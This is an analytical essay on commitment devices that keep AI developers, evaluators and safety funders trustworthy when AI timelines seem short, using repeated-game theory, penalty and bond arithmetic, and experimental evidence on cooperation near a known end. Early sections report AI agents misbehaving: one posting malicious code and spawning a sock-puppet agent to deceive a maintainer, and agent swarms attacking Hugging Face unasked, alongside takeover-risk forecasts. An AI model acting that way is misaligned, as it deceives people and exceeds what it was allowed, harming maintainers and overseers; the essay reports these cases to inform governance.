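# Commitment Devices That Keep AI Safety Actors Trustworthy When Time Seems Short

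## Commitment devices, the people they bind and the time pressure they face

A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance so that breaking a promise later is harder, easier to detect or more damaging to whoever breaks it. Companies that build advanced AI, and the people who oversee them, rely on many such arrangements, such as published safety policies, joint pledges, boards with special powers, outside audits and protection for employees who speak up. Outsiders see little of what happens inside an AI company, and the companies have strong commercial reasons to move fast, so a bare assurance of good conduct gives outsiders little reason for trust. These arrangements are also under unusual strain because many of the people who make the promises, or depend on them, think that AI could transform or wreck the world within a few years. Someone who believes that may see less value in having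 a good reputation in 2035.

### From intentions to backed promises

Economists have studied commitment devices mostly as a remedy for weak will. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, describe a runner, Rachel, who is about to start a ten-mile training session and suspects she will end up walking. She signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. Let B be the dollar value she places on running once she is on the road, and C the dollar value she places on avoiding the effort. She walks without the contract because B is smaller than C, but runs with it if B + 1,000 is greater than C.

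The same inequality shows how the device can fail. If the run hurts badly enough, Rachel pays the penalty and walks. She may also learn something during the run, such as that her knee is giving out, that makes keeping the contract a mistake. Companies can likewise argue that new information has made an old safety promise a mistake, and sometimes they will be right.

Bryan and colleagues place commitment devices on a scale from hard to soft. A savings account that forfeits interest when the saver misses a deposit is hard, while a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is soft, since the only penalty for raiding it is a little guilt. Their review leaves out arrangements meant to change other people's behaviour, such as the doomsday device in *Dr. Strangelove*, which exists to deter an enemy. AI commitments need a wider definition that includes these arrangements, because a developer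 that promises to hold back a dangerous model may doubt its own resolve under competition, but also wants regulators, staff and rivals to believe the promise.

An intention is a plan that its holder may drop without wronging anyone. A promise gives other people a claim on the person who made it. A commitment device adds a consequence for breaking the promise, such as a payment, intervention by a regulator, or at least somebody noticing. People often fail to carry out intentions that nothing else backs. Bryan and colleagues cite a study that followed 3,000 people who made resolutions in 2007, of whom 52% were confident of success and 12% succeeded.

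*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contains all of these. It describes voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time", which is an intention. Amodei also writes that if Anthropic stopped believing that safe AI was possible, "we would stop". This is a bare promise, since Anthropic would be the judge of its own beliefs. The backed promise concerns embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to admitting them and had begun working with some by November. Their presence makes a breach of a safety policy harder to hide, but the arrangement is voluntary and Anthropic could end it, so it doesn't make any promise irrevocable.

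### Who makes the promises, and what trustworthiness asks of them

Most of the promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Evaluators check on these companies. The best-known evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests models and investigates incidents, and depends on the companies for much of its access. Government institutes do similar work with public authority. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports on a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own, posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, then created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and helped persuade the human maintainer.

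Nonprofits and funders are also part of the field. They pay for research, lend credibility and in some cases help to govern a company, so their failures affect the rest of the field. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been a celebrated donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers and supports a good deal of AI safety work. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning.

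The actors also include individual employees and researchers, who often move between these institutions. For example, according to the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano led work at OpenAI on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In a field this small, the person who checks a company one year may have worked there before and may help to govern it afterwards. These moves spread expertise but make independence hard to achieve.

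These actors are trustworthy when they keep their promises, report truthfully, and do not act in secret on matters that affect others. They defect when they break a promise or a shared rule to gain an advantage, whether their motive is profit or saving lives.

Truthful reporting can require more than avoiding false statements. Leahy and Gabe, who want work toward human-level AI to stop, argue that hiding one's beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people is lying, whatever the intention. They mean safety advocates who keep quiet about their real views to seem reasonable. Few professions hold their members to so strict a standard, and a negotiator could hardly follow it, but something close to it seems right for evaluators. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes from inside METR that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie outright,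 but should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. The remedy is to publish as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra also finds that companies' own claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Such vagueness weakens a promise, because nobody can show that the company has broken it.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders asks people who make high-risk decisions to seek authority as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow. The cautionary example is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb while most of Congress knew nothing of it. Saunders accepts that some secrets are legitimate but sets an extremely high bar for keeping them from a legislature. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd worries that one or two companies could secretly start an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build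 better AI systems. Companies should not hide decisions from the people who will bear the consequences, but they need not publish everything. Christiano wants developers to guard their models and training methods far more closely than they do, because thieves could otherwise take them.

### Short horizons in 2026

A short horizon is the belief that decisive AI systems, or a catastrophe, will arrive within a few years. People close to the technology stated this belief openly in the autumn of 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discussed an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similarly bad aims could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps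 do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, on 9 November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) records that he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and nobody who wanted to stop them could. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and saw a meaningful risk even in the next 6 to 12 months. A week later he told Patel that the risk of takeover over the coming year looked more like 10% than 1%. He also gave perhaps one chance in three that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, would arrive within a year if development did not slow.

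These are the judgments of well-placed people, and such judgments change. In 2023, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano* episode gave his timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The older and newer figures probably describe slightly different events, but the gap between them is still wide. Christiano also does not speak for his colleagues. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he gave the more recent interview as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view that developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now.

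In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all, which would be a fair question even if Amodei were entirely sincere.

### Endgame reasoning

Endgame reasoning is the argument that because the end is near, future trust is no longer worth protecting. It deserves to be put as strongly as possible, since the people most likely to feel its pull are neither stupid nor selfish. It runs roughly like this:

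1. Keeping a costly promise pays off later, because other people remember it and will deal with you again.
2. If decisive AI arrives within two or three years, most of that "later" never comes. Either a catastrophe leaves nobody to hold a grudge, or the world changes so much that old reputations count for little.
3. Penalties arrive late too. A lawsuit or an official inquiry can take years, and may finish after the outcome that mattered.
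4. Meanwhile the stakes are enormous. With some eight billion people alive, an act that lowers the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million lives in expectation, before anyone counts future generations.
5. Rivals face the same pressures, so an actor who keeps faith alone may simply hand the decision to someone less scrupulous.
6. A well-meaning actor should therefore break the promise, hide the finding or act alone whenever that improves the odds.

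The $1,000 deters Rachel, the runner, only if she expects her friend to be around to collect it. Game theorists make this point formally with models of repeated dealings. After FTX collapsed, some effective altruists concluded publicly that a strict utilitarian who expected powerful AI soon would have to approve of fraud that paid for safety research. They meant this as a reason for the movement to commit itself to ordinary moral rules.

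The forecast may be wrong. Even on Christiano's figures, there is about a two-in-three chance that superintelligence does not arrive within the year. Someone who sacrifices their reputation because of those figures will most likely still be dealing with the same regulators and colleagues a year later, but will no longer be believed. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, similarly argued in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022) that skipping sleep makes sense if the emergency lasts five hours but very little sense if it lasts a year. She would not have been surprised if the period of highest risk from AI came within a couple of years or took more than thirty to arrive.

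The figure of eight million lives also depends on a shakier forecast, that the breach would help. If the breach instead raises the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, the same arithmetic gives eight million lives lost. In *Ethical Design Patterns* (2025), Salamon observes that efforts to reduce existential risk from AI seem to have backfired fairly often. In Salamon's account, rules such as "tell the truth" are useful because people who follow them interfere less with one another's plans, which makes the results of an action easier to predict. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *What Deontological Bars?* that far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than are. A rule with an exception for brilliant forecasters would therefore mostly exempt people who only believe they are brilliant.

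A short horizon reduces the value trust will have later, but it also makes trust more valuable in the months that remain, because people need trust most in a crisis. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency, and who speaks to the public when false messages flood their feeds. Whoever speaks will be addressing people who have no time to check the evidence. A developer that has found something alarming in its own model and wants its rivals to stop is in the same position. Salamon's list of resources to have in hand as AI approaches starts with accurate trust in one another's words, followed by integrity.

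This reply does not cover every case. Salamon grants that a brief emergency with a well-understood remedy can justify using up long-term resources, and an actor who felt certain of the date, the remedy and never being found out would dismiss most of the reply. People under pressure can talk themselves into such certainty, which is a good reason to set up arrangements beforehand that keep working after the person who made the promise no longer finds the reply persuasive.

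Anyone who publicly promises to pause, or to meet safety conditions before proceeding, has more to lose by breaking the promise, because staff, customers and journalists can quote it back to them. Joint pledges add the risk that if one company defects, its rivals will too. Independent boards, trusts and nonprofit control give people with less to gain from speed the power to overrule managers. Laws that require published safety records make false or missing reports easier to detect and can penalize them. External audits make detection more likely by showing the evidence to people who do not answer to the company's managers. Whistleblower channels do the same through employees who already know what happened. A norm against secret unilateral action obliges a person or group considering a consequential step to involve the others it would affect in the decision.

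## How a short horizon weakens a promise and what a device can change

Game theorists can calculate how much future interaction two parties must expect before keeping a promise is in their interest. Their standard tool is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose two frontier developers have promised each other to run a full set of safety tests before every release. Each can keep the promise or quietly skip the slow tests. Their payoffs are as follows, with the first developer's listed first.

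| | Second developer keeps the promise | Second developer skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| First developer keeps the promise | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First developer skips tests | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are 5 for the temptation to defect (T), 3 for the reward for mutual cooperation (R), 1 for the punishment for mutual defection (P) and 0 for a player who cooperates alone (S). The letters follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. Nobody has measured payoffs like these for real companies, so the numbers and everything calculated from them are illustrations.

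If the developers face this choice only once, each does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. A developer that skips them gets 5 instead of 3 if the other runs them, and 1 instead of 0 if the other skips them too. Both therefore skip the tests and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had run them.

### How much future cooperation needs

Now suppose the developers face the choice every year, and each keeps the promise until the other breaks it, then never cooperates again. A payoff next year counts for less than a payoff today because the developers are impatient and because the relationship may end first. Let δ be the product of time preference (what a payoff certain to arrive next year is worth today) and the continuation probability (the chance that the relationship, with its rewards and penalties, lasts into the next year).

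Keeping the promise for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings T once and then P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise pays when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to **δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**.

With the payoffs in the table the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

With a yearly time preference of 0.95, a developer that sees a 10% chance of the end each year has a δ of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and cooperation holds comfortably. At a 50% yearly chance, δ falls to 0.475 and cooperation narrowly fails, because keeping the promise is worth about 5.7 and breaking it about 5.9. Cooperation starts to fail at a yearly risk of roughly 47%. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year would give a δ of about 0.63 if the same risk recurred every year and superintelligence wiped out all old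 rewards and penalties. The promise would still be worth keeping on these payoffs.

Cooperation requires δ to be above the threshold for both developers. If the first knows that the second expects the end within months, it can foresee the breach and has no reason to keep cooperating until then. Each developer acts on the δ it believes in, so a mistaken forecast can destroy cooperation as thoroughly as a correct one.

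More frequent checks can partly offset a short horizon. Suppose the developers inspect each other's testing every quarter, and all the payoffs shrink in proportion, so that three months of cheating brings a quarter of the yearly gain. The threshold stays at 0.5 because the ratios between the payoffs haven't changed. But the 50% yearly risk, spread over four rounds, gives a quarterly δ of about 0.83 (the fourth root of 0.475), so cooperation holds again. Although the end is no further away, a developer that cheats now gains less before the other responds.

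Frequent checks work only when the gain from skipping tests builds up gradually. If one skipped test let a developer take the whole year's payoff of 5 in a single quarter, the threshold would rise to about 0.89 and quarterly checks would fail. Frequent checks therefore guard better against slow erosion, such as a little less testing with every release, than against one decisive breach.

### Penalties and bonds that come too late

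Many promises rest on a fine or an award of damages rather than on a partner's permanent retaliation. Let g be the gain from breaking the promise, q the chance that somebody detects and proves the breach, F the size of the penalty and d the delay in years before the penalty lands. Seen from the moment of temptation, the expected penalty is q times F, shrunk by δ once for every year of delay. It deters if

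**q · δ^d · F ≥ g**.

A penalty three years away deters about 63% as much as an immediate one for the developer that sees a 10% yearly risk (0.855³), and about 11% as much for the one that sees a 50% risk (0.475³). Suppose that breaking a promise would gain a company $10 million and that it has an even chance of getting away with it. To deter the company, a penalty three years away would have to be about $32 million in the first case and $187 million in the second. A penalty imposed within three months would only have to be about $24 million, even at the 50% risk. A legislature that can't increase a fine eightfold might still be able to have it imposed sooner.

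People may not respond to delay as smoothly as the formula assumes. *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (2020), a controlled experiment on the timing of punishment, found a non-monotonic relation between delay and deterrence, so a longer wait did not always weaken deterrence. Someone who dreads a punishment may prefer to get it over with. The formula is most plausible for monetary penalties, which almost everyone would rather pay later.

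A refundable bond with a late refund is nearly as weak as a late fine, even though the company hands over the money in advance. Suppose a developer deposits $100 million with a trustee, who will return it in three years if the developer has kept its promise. Nobody then has to pursue a company that has gone bankrupt or can afford years of litigation. But once the developer has paid, all it can still lose is the refund. Even if the trustee is sure to catch a breach, a refund three years away is worth about $63 million today at the 10% yearly risk and $11 million at the 50% risk. Interest that exactly offset the developer's impatience would raise the second figure only to $12.5 million. For a bond, d therefore has to be measured to the date of the refund.

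Returning the money in twelve equal quarterly instalments would raise the developer's initial stake at the 50% risk to about $36 million. The stake would shrink with each instalment, so the trustee would need new deposits to keep the promise backed. A continuing benefit that the developer would lose immediately on a breach, such as a licence to operate, doesn't shrink in this way.

### When everyone knows the last round

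Cooperation is harder to sustain when everyone knows the end date than when, as in these examples, the end could come in any year. Suppose both developers are certain that 2029 is their last round. In 2029 neither can lose future cooperation by skipping the tests, so both skip them. In 2028 each knows that the other will skip the tests next year whatever happens now, so neither has a reason to run them that year either. The same reasoning applies to 2027, and so on back to the present. Game theorists call this backward induction, and in this game it rules out cooperation from the first round, however distant the last one is.

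The argument doesn't require an exact date. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, it also works if the players know that the continuation probability will fall below a critical level and stay there. If both developers were sure that the yearly risk would pass 47% in 2029 and never come down, each would expect defection in 2029 and could start the induction from that year. But each would also have to be sure that the other had made the same calculation and expected the same of them. According to the entry, this is implausible even for a shopkeeper and a customer, and forecasts about AI differ far more than estimates of how long a shopkeeper will live. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

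Doubt about the other player's character can have the same effect. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) analyzes a game with a known last round and two players, Row and Column. Column believes that Row is probably a calculating egoist, but allows a small chance, ε, that Row can only play Tit for Tat, which means cooperating first and then copying Column's last move. If Row ever fails to return Column's cooperation, Column knows that Row is an egoist, and neither cooperates again. An egoistic Row therefore imitates a Tit for Tat player while many rounds remain, and Column cooperates because it gains too.

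Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on ε and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. After rescaling to match their model, the payoffs in the table give a cut-off of about 3 + 6/ε rounds, leaving aside equilibria that the players could jointly improve on. If Column thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Row is principled (ε = 0.1), both cooperate until about 63 rounds remain, whether the game lasts a hundred rounds or ten thousand.

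That is encouraging for long relationships but less so for short ones. Three years of quarterly rounds is only 12 rounds, all within the final stretch where the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each side could observe the other's conduct every week, there would be 156 rounds, and the same one-in-ten doubt would secure cooperation for about the first 93. Cooperation may last longer than these figures suggest, because Kreps and colleagues say their limits are loose. Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* also found experimental support for the model.

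The doubt can be indirect. Column may know that Row is an egoist, but if Row isn't sure that Column knows, Row will keep pretending otherwise and Column will pretend to believe it. Cooperation ends when Row's egoism becomes common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. A company or movement that openly embraces endgame reasoning does much to create that knowledge about itself, even if it never breaks a promise.

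Reputation still does not reliably sustain cooperation. In a second version of the model, Kreps and colleagues let each player suspect that the other simply enjoys mutual cooperation. Either cooperation or mutual defection can then last until near the end of the game, depending on what each player expects of the other.

### What a device can change

In the penalty formula, a device can raise the chance of detection, increase the penalty, shorten the delay or reduce the gain from a breach. It can also remove the promiser's ability to choose. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, focused on this last option, which he called a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". His main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He can then truthfully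 tell the seller that a higher price isn't worth paying.

Schelling noticed that when a buyer commits to a maximum price through a bet with a third party, the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. Making the same bet with many people would make release harder, because the seller would have to deal with all of them. If a company's board can amend a safety promise on its own, no third party holds the company to it. Giving an outside body a veto helps only to the extent that the company can't replace, pay or persuade the body's members.

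Some devices remove the option of breaking a promise. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults and a rule at Yale that stopped instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it, which also spared them from students' pressure. A developer could similarly make it impossible to copy a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) without keys held by two separate people. A short horizon does little to weaken such a device, because it doesn't rely on later punishment. But it blocks good exceptions as well as bad ones. If Rachel's knee gave out, for example, she would still be bound to the run if nobody could release her.

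When the promiser can still break the promise, other people have to be able to recognize a breach. Schelling points out that a pledge of reputation requires both the original position and the final outcome to become public. The terms also have to leave little room for judgment. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. The announcement lacked credibility because the agency had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards has the same defect. Schelling's remedy is to attach the promise to something observable, even if it is only a rough stand-in for what people care about. For example, a completed test is easier to verify than a sincere effort to be safe.

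Schelling also recommends dividing a large exchange into small ones. If two people agree to give a million dollars each to the Red Cross, whoever gives second is tempted to cheat. If they alternate small gifts, neither ever risks more than one instalment, and both can see the value of continued trust. He calls this "the equivalence of continuity", and the quarterly checks rely on the same principle. Two developers could exchange test results one model at a time instead of promising full disclosure at the end.

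The remaining approach is to put something valuable at risk. Economists call the thing at risk a hostage, though it is usually property. Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) distinguishes threats, which try to seize an advantage over a rival, from commitments that both sides make to protect a relationship. Raub's *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009) gives the example of an employer who pays for training and fears that the employee will then leave for a better offer. The employee can buy a house near the job, which makes leaving expensive. In Raub's simplest model, the hostage binds if losing it outweighs T − R, the gain from betrayal. With the payoffs in the table, the hostage must be worth more than 2. It works even if the two sides never deal with each other again, provided the loss comes promptly.

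A hostage can also compensate the injured party and reveal something about whoever offers it. Raub shows that it can do the latter only if a reliable person gives up less by offering it than an unreliable one would. A bond with a distant refund roughly meets this condition, because it costs far more to someone who doubts that the refund date will ever matter. A developer's willingness to post one is therefore some evidence that it expects to be around. But the same cost will put off the developers with the shortest horizons, whose promises most need backing.

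Cash makes a risky hostage because its holder may want to keep it. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, warns that the holder may provoke a breach or exploit a technicality, and that no contract foresees every dispute. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally has to hand one over, and he should send the ugly one because her captor will be less tempted to find an excuse to keep her. Similarly, a rival that stood to receive a developer's forfeited bond would have a motive to allege violations. Something that only the promiser values, like the employee's house, is safer. If the hostage is cash, an independent trustee could destroy the forfeited money or give it to a party with no say in the verdict.

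A hostage can be too large. Raub finds that when a promiser can lose the hostage through bad luck as well as bad faith, there is a limit to how much anyone will agree to post. An AI company can honestly run every test it promised and still release a model that causes harm. If the company would forfeit its bond after any serious accident, it may refuse to post the bond, or post it and then hide accidents.

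### Defectors who act from conviction

Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes two cases in which a hostage failed to secure a promise. In Norse myth, the wolf Fenrir lets the gods tie him up only after the god Tyr puts his right hand in the wolf's mouth. The gods refuse to release Fenrir, and Tyr loses the hand. In twelfth-century England, John Marshal promised to surrender Newbury Castle to King Stephen unless help came within three days, and gave his son William as a hostage. John used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons.

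Fenrir and Stephen both overestimated how much the other side valued the hostage compared with what it would gain by breaking its promise. Stephen then failed a second time by not carrying out his threat, since killing William would have gained him nothing once John had broken his word. A regulator that would have to shut down an important company to punish it could be in a similar position, and the company may know it.

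People who break promises to save lives are an extreme case of John Marshal's problem. In the earlier case for endgame reasoning, a breach saves eight million lives in expectation. Even at $1 million a life, the gain g would be $8 trillion, which no fine can match. Such a person may also accept prison willingly, as people engaged in civil disobedience have done. Making the penalty faster or more certain hardly helps, because the defector has already decided that the breach is worth the punishment.

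Preventing the breach works better than punishing it. Let s be the chance that other people stop the breach before it achieves its purpose. The expected gain falls to (1 − s) · g, and the condition becomes q · δ^d · F ≥ (1 − s) · g. If s is 0.9, a gain of $8 trillion shrinks to $800 billion. That is still far more than any fine, so the convinced defector may well try, but nine attempts in ten would fail. Examples of such prevention are two-person control over model weights and an outside evaluator who notices a skipped test while there is still time to delay the release. These safeguards can work even if the defector doesn't fear future penalties, but they can fail if the other key-holder or the evaluator shares the defector's conviction, which is a real danger in a company whose staff all believe the same forecast.

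Disputing g can also help, since g is the defector's own estimate. When several well-meaning people privately consider the same step, the one who most overestimates its benefits is most likely to take it. Requiring them to make their case to someone outside the group can expose a bad estimate before anyone acts on it. But sometimes the estimate will be right. An employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement to reveal a concealed danger is also a defector acting from conviction, and an arrangement that stopped every such person would keep some dangers hidden.

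Urgency can raise g even for people with no special convictions. A developer that fears a rival will release first may value the weeks it would save by skipping tests far more than it did a year earlier. Suppose a $100 million fine arrives after three years and the chance of detection is one half. The fine deters gains of up to about $31 million at the 10% yearly risk and about $5 million at the 50% risk. If urgency raised the gain from $4 million to $40 million, the fine would no longer deter a developer at either level of risk. As decisive AI comes to seem closer, the penalty deters less while the gain from breaking the promise grows, so a device set up in a calm year should be stronger than it needs to be at the time.

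### Where the model fits badly

The model assigns a payoff of zero to the end and everything after it, but people who worry about extinction care a great deal about how the end turns out, and may see breaking a promise as a way to improve it. The model also treats the date of the end as fixed, but skipping safety tests could bring a catastrophe closer. A developer that took this risk seriously would have a reason to keep its promise even if its rival could never punish it.

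The payoffs may also change. If the greater value of trust in a crisis raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and the developer with a 50% yearly risk would cooperate even with yearly rounds.

Finally, some races between developers may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. This is the case if each developer would prefer joint restraint to getting ahead alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. Either can hunt hare alone for a sure 3, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Neither gains by abandoning a partner who hunts stag, so they can cooperate even if they will never meet again, as long as each believes the other is at least 75% likely to hunt stag. For developers in that position, evidence that a rival has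 stopped would help more than a heavier penalty, however little time is left.

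## Evidence on trust near a known or expected end

Backward induction predicts that players who know which round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the last will never cooperate. This prediction failed in one of the first experiments on the game, which Dresher and Flood ran in 1950. Later experiments have shown that a known end does reduce cooperation, but usually more slowly and less completely than predicted.

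### Known and uncertain last rounds

A game with a known last round is often also a short game, so low cooperation could come from either feature. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) separated the two. In the experiment, 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, played for money against anonymous partners. In half the sessions, a roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether the pair would play again. In the other half, everyone knew the number of rounds in advance. A game with a three-in-four chance of continuing after each round lasts four rounds on average, so Dal Bó compared it with games of exactly four rounds.

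The table gives the share of players who cooperated in each round, leaving out each player's first three games under each set of rules.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10% | | | |
| Exactly two rounds | 13% | 7% | | |
| Two rounds on average | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| Four rounds on average | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

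In the first round of the four-round games, when both groups expected the same amount of play, 46% of players cooperated if the end was uncertain and 35% if they knew it. By the fourth round, the gap had widened to 35% against 11%. This is clean evidence about the effect of knowing the end, because neither group was rushed and both faced the same payoffs. However, the stakes were tiny, since a partner's betrayal cost a player at most about 33 cents.

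Dal Bó also tested the cooperation condition. With a 50% chance of continuing, the condition narrowly held under one set of payoffs (a threshold of 0.45) and narrowly failed under another (0.54). Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds where it held and in 3% where it failed. Students responded to a fairly small change in payoffs roughly as the formula predicts, but even where the condition held, both players defected in more than half of rounds.

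*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants and confirmed that people cooperate more when another round is more likely. By the seventh game, participants cooperated in 49% of opening moves where the condition held, against 14% where it did not. Even with a 90% chance of another round, opening cooperation ranged from 30% to 87%, depending on the payoffs.

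Their survey found less agreement on whether an uncertain end produces more cooperation than a known end when the expected length is the same. An experiment on trust matched Dal Bó's result. In an experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues on contributions to a shared fund, an uncertain end did not raise contributions, although contributions fell more sharply over the game when players knew which round was last.

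### Why cooperation outlasts the prediction

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, watched cooperation break down over many games. Their 212 participants at New York University played 20 or 30 games of known length, with a new random partner for each. Some played four-round games and others eight-round games, with either a strong or a mild temptation to defect.

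In the eight-round game with mild temptation to defect, first-round cooperation rose from 80% in the first 15 games to 88% in the later ones, while last-round cooperation fell from 9% to 3%. Players were learning to cooperate up to a chosen round and then defect. Excluding pairs whose cooperation failed immediately, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came about one round earlier with every ten games played.

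This is backward induction, but it happens very slowly. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player and used it to simulate play over many more games. In the eight-round game with a mild temptation to defect, simulated players still cooperated in the early rounds after 1,000 games. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%.

The difference lies mainly in how much there is to gain from trying to cooperate. Suppose a partner either cooperates until betrayed or always defects. Rescale the payoffs so that a round of mutual cooperation is worth 1 and a round of mutual defection 0. Let g be the extra gain from betraying a cooperator, ℓ the loss from being betrayed and H the number of rounds. If p is the chance that the partner is a cooperator, starting with cooperation is worth pH − (1 − p)ℓ and always defecting is worth p(1 + g). Cooperation is worth trying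 when

**p ≥ ℓ/(H − 1 + ℓ − g)**.

| | Lowest p at which cooperation is worth trying | Opening cooperation in games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Four rounds, strong temptation | 100% | 20% |
| Four rounds, mild temptation | 41% | 45% |
| Eight rounds, strong temptation | 41% | 57% |
| Eight rounds, mild temptation | 19% | 88% |

Many researchers had assumed that longer games produce more cooperation because people struggle to reason backward through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this with the two middle versions, one of which is twice as long as the other, though both require the same confidence in the partner. In the first 15 games, players cooperated in the opening round 49% of the time in both versions, and the later gap was not statistically significant. Extra rounds seem to help because they make successful cooperation more valuable, while a player who stops after the first betrayal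 still loses only ℓ.

For the two developers with illustrative payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, g is 1 and ℓ is 0.5. If both knew that they had three yearly rounds left, each would need to think the other was at least 33% likely to cooperate. With twelve quarterly rounds, that threshold falls to about 5%. The theorem of Kreps and colleagues gave no guarantee over twelve rounds, but it concerned players who calculate perfectly, whereas the new formula only compares a simple attempt at cooperation with giving up at the start.

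Fast reactions help even more. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, let pairs change their moves at any moment during a 60-second game. Everyone knew when it would end, yet the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions. When they divided the minute into eight rounds, cooperation was less than half as common. A defector has almost nothing to gain if the other player can respond within a second, which supports the case for frequent checks between developers. However, the players saw every defection immediately, while a skipped safety test may stay hidden for months.

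Some people also refuse to defect first. *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) describes an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. As players gained experience, the first defection came earlier in the game, but cooperation had mostly stabilized by the end of the first week. About 40% of the players never betrayed a cooperating partner first, even when this cost them a good deal of money. So a player who suspects that a partner won't defect first is often right. Andreoni and Miller had shown that such a suspicion matters by giving some players a 50% chance of facing a computer that played Tit for Tat. That group cooperated more than any other.

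Companies make decisions in groups, which may be less patient than individuals. Kagel and McGee had pairs of people discuss and choose each move together. These teams defected earlier than individuals did, and their cooperation unravelled faster, although it never disappeared.

### Governors, mayors and chief executives

Term limits give politicians a known last round with much higher stakes. In *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, Besley and Case (1995) compared American governors from 1950 to 1986 who could run again with those who could not. Taxes and spending changed when a term limit applied, but only under Democratic governors.

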